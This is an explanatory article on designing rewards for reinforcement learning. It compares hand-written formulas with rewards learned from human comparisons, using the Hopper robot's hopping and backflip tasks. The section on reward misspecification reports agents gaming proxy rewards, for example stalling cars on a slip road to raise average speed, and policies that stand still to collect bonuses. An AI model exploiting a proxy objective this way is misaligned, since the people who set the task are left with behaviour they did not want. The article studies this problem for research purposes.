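# Rewards for tasks that are easy to judge but hard to define: writing them by hand and learning them from human comparisons

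## What a reward function is, and why judging is easier than defining

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behavior to increase the total. The method's best-known early successes were in games such as Go and the Atari video games, where the existing score or winner can supply the number. Most tasks people want a machine to do have no built-in score, so somebody has to write a rule that produces one. That rule is the reward function, and writing it can be the hardest part of the job.

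### The Hopper

A simulated robot called the Hopper is a standard test case simple enough to describe completely. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, part of the documentation for a widely used library of training environments, describes a flat, two-dimensional figure made of a torso, a thigh, a leg, and a single foot that carries all the weight. Three motorized hinges connect the parts. An action is three numbers between −1 and 1, one for the turning force (torque) at each hinge. The agent picks a new action 125 times per simulated second, and a run lasts 1,000 steps by default, or eight simulated seconds.

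Before each action, the agent receives an observation, a list of eleven numbers. Five describe the pose by giving the torso's height, its tilt, and the angles of the three joints. The other six give how fast the torso moves forward, rises or falls, and rotates, and how fast each joint turns. By default, the list omits how far the Hopper has travelled, which encourages the agent to move the same way wherever it is. The observation contains no picture and no entry for "hopping" or "flipped over".

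The policy is the agent's rule for getting from an observation to an action, usually a neural network with (for the Hopper) eleven numbers going in and three coming out. The reward function takes the same observation and action and returns one number, r, for that moment. The return is the sum of these over time, commonly with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint paper from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues set it at 0.995 for their simulated robots, so a reward 200 steps ahead counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

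Nothing in this procedure refers to hopping, so the agent learns what the designer wants almost entirely through the reward. One exception is the usual practice of ending a run when the robot falls over, which also gives the agent information about the task. Christiano and colleagues removed that rule from their experiments for this reason.

The form of the reward also makes a backflip hard to define. In the basic set-up, the reward function scores one instant at a time, but a backflip is a crouch, a take-off, a full turn in the air and an upright landing, in that order. Whoever writes the formula has to score each moment so that this sequence earns a higher total than anything else the body can do.

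### Recognising, demonstrating and defining

Suppose someone wants the Hopper to do a backflip. They might be able to recognise one, meaning they can tell which of two attempts is closer. They might be able to demonstrate one by driving the robot through the motion. Or they might be able to define one as a function of the eleven observed numbers and the three torques.

A demonstration of the task would help a lot. Imitation learning trains the agent to copy example behaviour directly, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best available. Christiano and colleagues point out that neither method applies directly when people cannot produce the example, as with a robot that has many moving parts and a very non-human shape. Even the Hopper, a one-legged robot with only three joints, is too hard for a person to control, because the operator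 would have to choose three torques 125 times a second while keeping it from toppling. Filming a gymnast would not help much either, because a gymnast moves with a second leg and two arms that the Hopper lacks.

Recognising good behaviour requires none of this. In the 2017 experiments, the evaluators (the people judging the behaviour) watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the hired contractors among them took three to five seconds on average to answer.

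*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) ranks the ways a person can teach a machine by how much expertise each requires. Assigning a reward to every state the machine can be in requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the machine's attempt, and ranking two attempts. This order seems right for a backflip, but not for every task. Plenty of people who could not balance a pole upright could write a reward for it, because "keep the angle near zero" is already almost a formula. How much easier judging is than defining depends on the task, and for some tasks there is barely a difference.

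OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". In the accompanying paper, Christiano and colleagues went a little further, writing that it was unclear how to engineer a reward by hand for behaviours of this kind. Yet a footnote to the post contains a reward formula that OpenAI wrote by hand in two hours. It does make the robot flip, though OpenAI judged the result much less elegant than the flip learned from human feedback. "Challenging" is therefore about right, because a person can write a reward that produces a backflip but has trouble writing one that produces a good backflip.

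The paper's household examples are harder. Christiano and colleagues ask how one would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, when the reward must be "a function of the robot's sensors". A cook can see when an egg is done, but the reward function would have to calculate this from the robot's sensor readings, which might be camera pixels, joint angles and perhaps gripper pressure. One could use a simple formula that roughly captures the aim, but they warn that this often produces behaviour that does well on the formula and still leaves the person dissatisfied.

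### Why recognition does not supply the definition

Someone who can reliably pick the better backflip may be unable to write down what they are judging by. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of knowledge in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote of things that "we know but cannot tell". The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", is from his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His everyday example is that we can tell a friend's face from millions of others, even though almost any description of it would fit millions of strangers. British police at the time had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and so on, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even the result was only one clue among others. Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on the details in order to attend to the whole. We are aware of them through what they add up to, so we cannot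 list them on request, and when we attend to them one by one we tend to lose the whole.

A written reward for a backflip is like the verbal description. It names a few features (the torso turns backwards, it is high off the ground), but many movements fit, and a person would reject most of them on sight. Polanyi was writing about human knowledge in general, so applying his point to rewards is an analogy, but it holds up well. He accepts that motion studies can uncover some of the elementary acts in a skill, though never all of them. We would likewise expect a formula that produces a passable flip to capture some of what makes up a backflip, but not all of it.

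He also remarks that when we define a word by pointing at examples, we leave a gap that the learner has to bridge by their own intelligence. This applies to everything people have tried instead of formulas. Someone who picks the better of two clips is pointing at an example, and the machine has to infer what they were pointing at, with no guarantee of getting it right.

Even a goal that people can state in words may be hard to turn into a formula. For the ordinary hopping task, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors in writing that the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right, and that if two clips were roughly tied on that, the one with the higher centre was better. Any adult can apply these instructions, but a programmer who wants to turn them into a sum of rewards has to decide how close counts as "roughly tied" and how much forward speed a given amount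 of height is worth. The contractors made these decisions by eye hundreds of times, probably without noticing that they were doing so.

Some parts of a task are easier to define than to judge because they are not visible. The standard rewards for these simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, which a viewer cannot see. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty because it did not represent anything a human judge would respond to. An engineer worried about worn-out motors would want it back, and would have to write it as a formula because it can't be learned from people's judgments of clips.

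### Learning from preferences before 2017

Asking experts for rankings instead of rewards predates the backflip by several years. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarm robotics, in which many small, unreliable robots work together. The goal is defined for the whole swarm, so it is usually unclear what any single robot should do, and an expert can hardly demonstrate it. She can still say which of two performances came closer to the goal. In the paper's method, the robot performs and the expert ranks the performance against earlier ones. A program then fits a scoring function to the rankings and looks for a policy that scores higher, and the robot performs again.

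The score was simple. The program grouped the readings in the robot's sensor and motor log into clusters of similar moments, and described each performance by the fraction of time spent in each cluster, u₁, u₂ and so on. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

The program chose the weights so that each preferred performance outscored its rival by a set margin, while keeping the weights small and adding a penalty for any ranking it could not satisfy. This amounts to a reward of w₁ for every moment in the first cluster, w₂ for every moment in the second, and so on. It is about the simplest kind of learned reward, which is a reward that a program fits to human judgements.

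The next step was to learn more from each ranking. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the program consider the many weightings consistent with the rankings so far and choose its next performance by how much it expected to gain from the expert's answer. They tested this on a simulated car that has to reach the top of a hill and on drug dosing for simulated cancer patients. After only about 15 rankings, the method caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's example. But the "expert" doing the ranking was a few lines of code, so somebody had already defined success in both tasks. For the cancer problem, the code preferred whichever treatment left the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. The experiments are good evidence that rankings carry enough information to learn from, but little evidence about goals that nobody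 can write down.

Much the same is true of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Their motivation was the one above, that an expert may recognise good behaviour in a complex robot without being able to demonstrate it. They also made the expert's work easier by showing pairs of short clips that begin from the same state, where Akrour's group had shown whole performances. In exchange, they assumed a lot: that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like what that policy would have done, that the policy is built on a set of features of the state, and that a simulator can start the robot from any state the program requests. An automated expert with hand-designed target policies answered all the questions.

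In 2014, Akrour and colleagues objected that Wilson's 2012 method needs someone who already knows which starting states are worth looking at, and that their own 2012 method, APRIL, made the expert sit through long demonstrations, which invites mistakes. Their new version explicitly allowed for mistakes. It assumes that the user always ranks two performances correctly when they differ by more than some threshold. Below that threshold, the chance of an error rises as the difference shrinks, reaching 50% when the two are equally good.

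Akrour and colleagues' 2011 and 2012 papers assumed a reward that is linear in features built from the robot's own log, with no knowledge of the task. Christiano and colleagues later described the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded, which is unfair to these two papers. The more serious restriction was scale. As Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2011, the number of clusters grows exponentially with the number of independent ways in which the sensor readings can vary. This is manageable for a small robot with a few infra-red sensors, but the approach would not scale to the screen of a video game.

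The 2017 work kept the reward function but replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and, in its main experiments, the automated expert with people. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), the DeepMind half of the team, stressed in *Learning through human feedback* that the system separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour, and that people with no technical experience could teach it a goal without specifying one in advance. The system addresses a narrow difficulty, in which somebody can judge the behaviour and an algorithm can maximise a reward, but nobody has a good formula to connect the two. Learning from comparisons supplies a formula that no person wrote, and the agent maximises it as literally as it would a written one. Only experiments can show whether the fitted formula comes closer to what the evaluator meant, and the answer may differ between tasks.

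## Writing the reward by hand for hopping forward and for a backflip

Hopping forward is the easier of the two tasks to define, because a formula that fits on one line is good enough. The Farama Foundation gives the current reward for each step as

reward = upright bonus + forward speed − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The forward speed is the distance in metres that the torso moved to the right during the step, divided by the step's length of 0.008 seconds. It is negative if the robot moves left. The upright bonus ("healthy reward" in the documentation) is 1 for every step on which the robot stays within certain limits. The last term subtracts a small amount based on the size of the three torques.

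The speed term rewards the goal of moving forward, the bonus rewards not falling, and the penalty discourages needlessly large torques. At its default weight the penalty has little effect, since even with all three motors at full power it comes to 0.003 per step, or 3 points over a whole run. The limits on the torso's height and tilt have much more effect, because breaking either one ends the run and the robot earns nothing further. The torso starts 1.25 metres up and has to stay above 0.7 metres, and it may not tilt by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction.

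Researchers still use this reward. For instance, *WestWorld*, a 2026 paper about a model that predicts the motion of many kinds of robot, uses the same formula with its sign reversed as the cost to minimise for forward hopping.

### Three runs and their totals

Because a step lasts 0.008 seconds, a second spent upright and a metre travelled to the right are each worth 125 points. Leaving out the tiny effort penalty, the total for a run is

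total = 125 × (seconds upright + metres travelled to the right)

A robot that stands still for the full eight seconds earns 1,000. One that moves right at a steady 2 metres per second covers 16 metres and earns 3,000. One that throws itself forward, averages 1.5 metres per second, and tips past the limit after 60 steps, a little under half a second, earns 150. The documentation lists a reward threshold of 3,800, which a robot reaches by travelling 22.4 metres in the eight seconds, about the pace of a jog.

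These totals put the three robots in a sensible order. But training usually discounts later rewards, and this changes the comparison:

| Behaviour | No discount | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 199 | 100 |
| Moves right at 2 m/s for 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 596 | 300 |
| Dives right at 1.5 m/s, falls after 60 steps | 150 | 130 | 113 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the dive scores higher than standing still, because rewards more than a few hundred steps away add almost nothing to the total. Steady movement scores highest in every column, but an agent that starts with random movements has not discovered it yet and may settle for one of the other two. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), which includes the Hopper among six locomotion tasks, describes the same two behaviors, staying at the starting point and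 diving slowly forward, as ones that robots can get stuck in early in training.

The size of the upright bonus affects which of these the agent learns. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, with ten runs for each, and then scored the results without the bonus. A bonus of 1 did far better than the others. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced and never took a step. Their walker's reward has some extra penalties, but the Hopper's reward suggests why this happens. With no bonus, standing still earns nothing and even a short dive earns something. With a bonus of 5, standing still earns 5,000 and moving at 2 metres per second earns 7,000. Moving earns only 40% more and risks a fall, which would forfeit the reward from the rest of the run.

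Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, reached a different conclusion about the bonus. Their method changes the numbers in a policy in random directions and moves towards whatever raises the total. With the bonus in place, it found policies that stood still for a thousand steps, so they subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final scoring. The method then reached the usual score thresholds on the Hopper and several other robots. They also noticed how much the bonus can inflate a policy's score. The simulated humanoid gets 5 points per step for not falling, so one that stands motionless collects nearly 5,000, twice the threshold one earlier group had set for the task.

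Reda's group needed the bonus, but Mania's group had to remove it. The difference probably lies in the learning algorithms, although the robots and simulators also differed. Reda and colleagues describe the bonus as reward shaping, which means extra reward that helps the agent learn. The 1 in the formula does not measure how much anybody values an upright Hopper, and the right value seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

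### No term for hopping

The formula has no term for hopping. If a robot could slide along on its foot at 2 metres per second with its torso upright, it would earn the same 3,000 points as one that hopped. Height makes no difference as long as the torso stays above 0.7 metres. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper*, a version of the task, reports separate rewards for going forward, jumping high and using little effort. To recover the standard reward, one gives going forward a weight of 1, jumping high a weight of 0 and using little effort a weight of 0.001.

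The Hopper presumably hops anyway because a one-legged body has few other ways to move forward quickly. The designer of the body has therefore already partly specified the behaviour.

The instruction that Christiano and colleagues gave their human evaluators does not mention hopping either. Its first priority was for the robot's centre to move right, with the centre's height as a tiebreaker. It defined the centre as the joint closest to the robot's "pointy end" and ranked moving left below not moving at all. The formula is similar, but it measures the progress of the torso rather than a joint. Height always has some value under the instruction, and it affects the formula's reward only at the 0.7-metre limit. The instruction also has no upright bonus, so an evaluator who followed it literally would prefer a clip of a robot diving forward to a clip of one standing still. Over a whole undiscounted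 run, the formula gives 1,000 points for standing still and 150 for diving forward.

Still, both describe roughly the same behaviour, and a programmer can write the formula for this task in a few minutes. That made hopping useful as a test with a known answer. Christiano and colleagues could hide the formula from the agent, train the agent on comparisons, and score the result with the formula. They could also replace the human evaluator with a program that always picked the clip with the higher reward. They acknowledged that the rewards for all their standard robot tasks were at most quadratic in the observed numbers, and that a simpler way of learning rewards would have been enough for those tasks alone. Success at hopping is therefore weak evidence that the method works on tasks with no known formula.

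A short formula is not the only possible one, of course. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), which trains robots from camera images, uses this reward for its Hopper:

reward = forward speed + height term + 1 − (tilt ÷ maximum tilt)² − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The height term penalises a crouch much more strongly than it rewards extra height. The weight on effort is a hundred times the standard weight, and a reward that shrinks smoothly as the robot leans replaces the tilt limit that ends the run. A designer can evidently encourage an upright posture through the bonus, the ending rule or a separate term.

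Such choices can affect which learning algorithms succeed. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared the standard Hopper with a version from DeepMind whose reward always lies between 0 and 1 and whose runs continue after a fall. Both tasks are supposed to make the Hopper hop forward. They trained three algorithms 30 times each on both versions. Two of the algorithms matched or beat the third on the standard version but earned nothing on DeepMind's. The DeepMind robot also has an extra joint, so the reward may not be the whole explanation.

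### What the ending rule gives away

When a fall ends the run, an agent can learn to balance from a reward that doesn't measure balance. Suppose the reward is 1 on every step, whatever the robot does. A run that ends in a fall after 60 steps earns 60 points and a full run of 1,000 steps earns 1,000, so the agent learns to stay up. If the reward is −1 on every step, the agent learns to fall as quickly as possible. But if every run lasts exactly 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls, a constant reward gives every behaviour the same total, so the agent learns nothing.

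If the rule for ending a run hints at the reward, it is hard to test whether a program has really learned the reward from people. The documentation for imitation, a software library for this kind of research, gives two classic test tasks as examples, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. In both, the program only needs to learn whether the reward is positive or negative, because the ending rule supplies the rest of the information. The documentation also cites a result in which GAIL, an algorithm for imitating an expert, reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. By default, the library stops with an error if someone tries to train its reward-learning methods on runs of varying length, but it allows exceptions. If the ending rule is trivial and the behaviour complicated, the hint leaves most of the problem unsolved. The documentation's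 example is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube without falling over.

Christiano and colleagues replaced the ending rule in the standard robot tasks with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn about this penalty like any other part of the reward. Their Atari experiments also leaked information about the reward, so they withheld the signal that the player had lost a life and blacked out the score on the screen.

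Christiano and colleagues also dropped the effort penalty, which depends on information that evaluators cannot supply. If they had kept it during training, some of the agent's good behaviour might have come from the penalty and not from people's answers. Keeping it in the scoring formula would have taken points from the agent for something no evaluator could see. At the Hopper's default weight, the penalty is at most 3 points in a run, so dropping it made little difference. At the 2026 formula's weight of 0.1, it can reach 0.3 on every step, and dropping it would change the task noticeably.

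How much an ending rule helps seems to vary. Voelcker and colleagues also switched it off in the standard Hopper while keeping the written reward. Two of the three algorithms did about as well as before, and the third struggled. The difference was larger for DIAYN, a method that uses no task reward and looks for behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its inventors had reported a variety of dynamic movements on the standard Hopper. On DeepMind's version, which has no ending rule, the robot went directly into a fixed pose for each supposed skill and stayed there. The two robots are again not identical, but Voelcker and colleagues offer a convincing explanation: static poses are the easiest behaviours to tell apart, and the robot can't reach many of them if the run ends when it topples. Readers of the original results could easily have credited DIAYN with something that the ending rule contributed.

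The standard Hopper's tilt rule prevents a backflip because it ends the episode once the robot tilts more than 0.2 radians. A robot turning at 5 radians per second passes that limit after 0.04 seconds, or five steps. Anyone who wants the Hopper to flip has to switch off the rule, or at least widen the limit, before the reward matters.

### OpenAI's formula for a backflip

The reward that OpenAI published for the Hopper's backflip is six lines of code. Written as a formula, it is

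reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor term + 0.05 × backward speed)

The code refers to the observation by position, counting from 0, and each position matches the current Gymnasium list:

| Term | In the code | What the numbers are |
|---|---|---|
| Backward spin | −ob[7] | Turning speed of the torso, sign reversed |
| Height | ob[0] | Height of the torso |
| Motor term | a[0]·ob[8] + a[1]·ob[9] + a[2]·ob[10] | Torque times turning speed at the thigh, leg and foot joints |
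| Backward speed | −ob[5] | Forward speed of the torso, sign reversed |

If the torso is 1.2 metres up and spinning backwards at 5 radians per second, with a motor term of 2 and a backward speed of 1 metre per second, the bracket is 1 + 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.61. The reward is then 5 × 1.61 = 8.05.

The backflip reward multiplies the robot's backward spin by the other terms, so a robot that jumps straight up without turning earns nothing, however high it gets. If the robot spins forwards, its reward is negative, and being higher off the ground makes it more negative. Multiplying the terms is sensible because adding them would let the agent collect the height reward by standing tall.

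Adding up the spin over time gives the angle turned, so the "1" in the bracket adds 2π ÷ 0.008, or about 785 points, for each full backward turn. (The observation caps spin at 10 radians per second, so a faster turn earns less.) The height term raises the total to about 1,070 for a turn at 1.2 metres and about 860 for one at 0.3 metres, which would mean rolling along the floor. On these two terms alone, a backward roll therefore earns 80% as much as a turn in the air. The Hopper is a chain of long rigid parts, so it is probably bad at rolling. If so, the shape of its body again makes the formula work better than it otherwise would.

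The motor term is largest when each motor pushes hard in the direction its joint is already moving, as in an explosive take-off. OpenAI's post does not explain the term, but it is presumably meant to encourage this kind of movement. The standard reward does nearly the opposite, since it penalizes effort. With three motors at full power on joints turning at 10 radians per second, the motor term would be 30. Its weight of 0.1 means this would add 3 to the bracket, about eight times what height adds at 1.2 metres. Without watching the robot, it is hard to guess which term will dominate.

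The formula has no term for landing upright. It uses six of the eleven observed numbers and omits the other five, which include the tilt of the torso and the angles of all three joints. It therefore gives the same score to an upright robot and an upside-down one if their speeds, torques and heights match. Landing on the foot helps only indirectly, because a robot that has collapsed on the floor can't easily start another flip. Christiano and colleagues wanted a sequence of backflips that each ended upright, and they reported that the agent trained on comparisons learned to do this consistently.

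OpenAI's team spent two hours on this formula, while the more elegant learned flip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of an evaluator's time. We should not read too much into this, because the team made one attempt at one formula, and the people who judged the two flips had developed the learning method and published two short animations as the evidence. A specialist with a week to work on the formula might have done better. It is easier to verify that the formula has no term for the landing, since anyone can read the code, and someone asked to describe a good backflip would probably mention the landing.

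### A flip by a real one-legged robot

Specialists later wrote a reward for a similar task, a front flip by a real one-legged robot. The robot weighs 12 kilograms and consists of a thigh, a calf and a flat foot. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained it in simulation with three definitions of spin in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*.

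The usual choice is to reward the turning speed of the robot's base, which here is the thigh. The resulting policy folded and straightened the knee very fast. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, but the calf's rotation cancelled it out, and the robot never left the ground. Next they tried angular momentum, which measures the rotation of the whole body and which the robot cannot build up by moving one part against another. This time it took off but did not get all the way round. It kept its leg extended and turned at only 4.8 radians per second, since this reward gave it no reason to tuck. What worked was whole-body turning speed:

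whole-body spin = angular momentum ÷ moment of inertia

The moment of inertia is larger when the mass is further from the centre, so the robot can raise this score by pulling its leg in. It did so, and its spin in mid-air rose from 7.4 to 10.6 radians per second, enough for a full turn.

OpenAI's formula also rewards the turning speed of a single part, the torso, yet it produced a flip. One likely reason is when each reward applies. OpenAI's reward applies at every moment and penalizes turning the wrong way, so the rewards and penalties from rocking back and forth mostly cancel out. Kang and colleagues rewarded spin only between 0.5 and 1.05 seconds into the movement, so the robot could fold its knee beforehand and straighten it when the reward began. This explanation is a guess, because the two bodies also differ.

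The final reward divides the two-second movement into three phases. There is no spin reward during take-off. In flight, the reward is the whole-body spin, capped at 10 radians per second, and during landing there is a penalty for any remaining angular momentum. The spin term multiplies a weighted sum of nine others, including terms for joint positions, foot slip, torque and the smoothness of the commands. Three more terms penalise the robot for approaching the limits of its joints and gears. Some of these terms are included because the movement has to work on a physical robot. Before the researchers added the penalty on gear loads, the robot completed one flip and broke an ankle gear on landing the second. With the penalty, it completed eight without damage.

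A person can therefore define a flip, including the landing, well enough for a real robot to perform it. Doing so required specialists in legged robots, a clock that gives the policy its current phase, and thirteen weighted terms. All three definitions of spin would have sounded reasonable to most people, and the differences became obvious only when Kang and colleagues trained a policy on each and looked at what it did.

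## Why a written reward misses the behaviour its author wanted

Kang and colleagues' three spin rewards were all sensible attempts to describe the same behaviour, but two of them failed because they measured something slightly different from a whole body turning over quickly. A reward that measures the right things can still fail if the author wants a whole movement but the formula scores single moments, if the author has other goals that compete with this one, or if the reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Training then makes any remaining error worse, because it searches for whatever scores highest.

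### Words that no sensor measures

Suppose a designer wants the Hopper to hop gracefully. None of the eleven observed numbers or three torques measures grace, so the designer has to construct a quantity that rises and falls with it. The designer might try smoothness and penalize sudden changes in joint speed, but a robot that stands still incurs no penalty. Adding a reward for forward speed rules out standing still, but sliding along steadily on the foot is smoother than hopping. Each correction excludes one unwanted movement, and the designer has to watch the video again to see what the formula still allows.

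*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical paper on what rewards can express, notes that a reward may fail to convey a task described in ordinary language because the two are at such different levels of abstraction. It also repeats an earlier complaint by Littman and colleagues that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure" on a robot scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Most people would agree that both are slightly bad, but a reward function needs a number for each, on the same scale as everything else the robot does.

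Designers who can't define the behaviour they want usually reward something they can measure instead. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested such substitutions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each task, they wrote a "true" reward and a flawed substitute, or proxy, then trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. In one task, cars joined a simulated motorway from a slip road. The aim was to keep journeys short, and the proxy rewarded high average speed, which seems like nearly the same thing. Some of the trained policies stopped the self-driving cars on the slip road. The far more numerous cars on the main road then no longer had to slow down to let them in, so the average speed rose. The average journey time also rose, because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

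Pan and colleagues built nine stand-in rewards across four simulated settings: traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Four used the wrong quantities, for instance by replacing one measure with another or leaving out a cost, and three of these led to a drop in the true reward. Another four used the right quantities with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a drop. The ninth, which measured speed only near the merge in the traffic simulation, also led to a drop. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about what the formula measures than about its exact weights.

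Sometimes the right measurement is possible in principle but unavailable to the robot. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Their reward used the exact positions of both bricks, which the simulator provides. They point out that a real laboratory would need extra instruments to find these positions. A reward that works in simulation may therefore be impossible to compute on a physical robot.

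### Goals that concern a whole movement

A perfect backflip leaves the Hopper standing upright, as it was before. If the tilt reading resets to zero after a full turn, the observation after the flip can be identical to the one before it. A reward function that takes only the current observation and action must give both moments the same reward, so it cannot include a bonus for having just completed a flip.

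OpenAI's formula avoids this difficulty by rewarding spin at every moment, which works because the spin at each moment adds up to the total rotation. A sum of rewards doesn't capture the order of events, because apart from discounting it is the same whatever order its terms come in. Physics fixes part of the order, since a robot can't land before it has taken off, and Kang and colleagues specified the rest with their clock and separate phases.

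The standard reward in reinforcement learning is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Many people in the field also accept the reward hypothesis, which is roughly that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of some reward. Abel and colleagues tested this for Markov rewards. In their work, a task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of stretches of behaviour, and a reward expressed the task if its totals agreed with that set or ranking. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

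A simple example is an agent on a grid whose state is just its position, (x, y). The task is to always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. No Markov reward gives all four of these policies a higher total than every other policy. A step up from a given square is right for an agent that has been moving up and wrong for one that has been moving right, but a Markov reward has to be the same for both.

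An even smaller example of theirs shows where the contradiction comes from. An agent has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the agent passes through one state and then the other, whatever it chooses.

- Choosing 1 and then 2 must beat choosing 1 and then 1, so action 2 has to earn more than action 1 in the second state.
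- Choosing 2 and then 1 must beat choosing 2 and then 2, so action 1 has to earn more than action 2 in the second state.

No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, because the value of the second choice depends on the first, but a Markov reward cannot depend on the first choice.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such cases are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and that share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The sets were drawn at random, not from tasks people care about, so we can't tell from these results how often a real designer would run into the problem.

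The usual remedy is to add the missing memory to the state. If the grid agent's state includes its previous move, a reward of 1 for every repeated move is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites follow-up work by Abel's group that resolves one of the counterexamples with a simple construction of this kind. It sets aside another because the preference behind it is odd, since the two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches and so produce the same behaviour. The limit therefore applies to rewards over a fixed description of the situation, and a richer description can remove it. For a backflip, the designer could add a turn counter and a marker for the current phase, but would need to know in advance which parts of the past matter. Including the whole past would be safe but impractical, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

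Even when a suitable Markov reward exists, the obvious one may be slightly wrong. Abel and colleagues used a textbook four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a floor so slippery that the agent often slides sideways. They wanted the agent to learn either of two extremely cautious policies, which never steer towards the fire from a neighbouring square and rely on slipping to make progress. Agents trained on the usual reward for this grid, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, came close to this behaviour but did not quite match it. Abel and colleagues then calculated a reward from the two policies, and agents trained on it learned one of them exactly.

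Abel and colleagues' algorithm for calculating a suitable reward runs quickly and reports when none exists. But it needs a complete list of the acceptable policies and a complete model of the environment. Someone who can only recognise a good backflip on sight has no such list. The calculated reward may also not work in another environment, since Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

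*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three more kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve an attitude to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For each, it derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express the task. Tasks with several objectives are the most familiar in practice, and designers normally handle them by giving each objective a weight.

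### Several wishes in one total

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes work with the video game company Ubisoft, measured how hard it is to find good weights. An agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena and also satisfy up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward was

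reward = main reward − w₁ × (looking away) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (out of energy)

The main reward covers progress towards the goal and reaching it. Each bracket is 1 when its description is true and 0 otherwise. If a weight is too low, the agent ignores the requirement, and if it is too high, the agent neglects the goal.

Roy tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven values produced agents that met it, and many of the agents also did well at reaching the goal. With the lava requirement added, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With a third requirement added, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met all three and performed well.

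The weights are hard to choose partly because a requirement such as "Look at the marker 90% of the time" sets how often something should happen, while its weight, w₁, sets how much reward the agent loses for each lapse. The designer can't work out one from the other, because the number of lapses at a given weight depends on the layout of the arena, the other two weights and how well the agent has learned. The number of combinations to try also grows quickly with the number of requirements. At seven values per weight, five requirements would take 16,807 training runs.

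Roy's alternative is to let the designer state how often each requirement must be met and have the program find the weights. During training, the weight on a requirement rises while the agent is breaking it and falls while the agent is keeping it. In the same arena, this method produced agents that reached the goal and met five requirements at once, but only after Roy added a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Before that, the agents met all five and made no progress on the goal.

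This success shows that an agent can meet many such requirements while doing the main task, so the 343 failures probably didn't happen because the requirements were impossible to meet. Each agent in the search trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five requirements trained for 10 million. Some of the 343 combinations of weights might have worked with more training, and a finer grid might have contained a good one. A designer can't tell from a failed run whether the weights were wrong or the training was too short.

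### Rewards for success alone, and hints that backfire

A reward of 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise avoids weights and substitutes. If the program can detect success, this reward is about as accurate as a reward can be. But the agent learns nothing from it until it succeeds by accident.

Popov and colleagues' arm had nine joints to control and 7.5 simulated seconds per attempt. When rewarded only for success, it learned to pick up a brick and to stack one that was already in its gripper. It never learned to pick up a brick and then stack it, because random movements almost never do both in a row.

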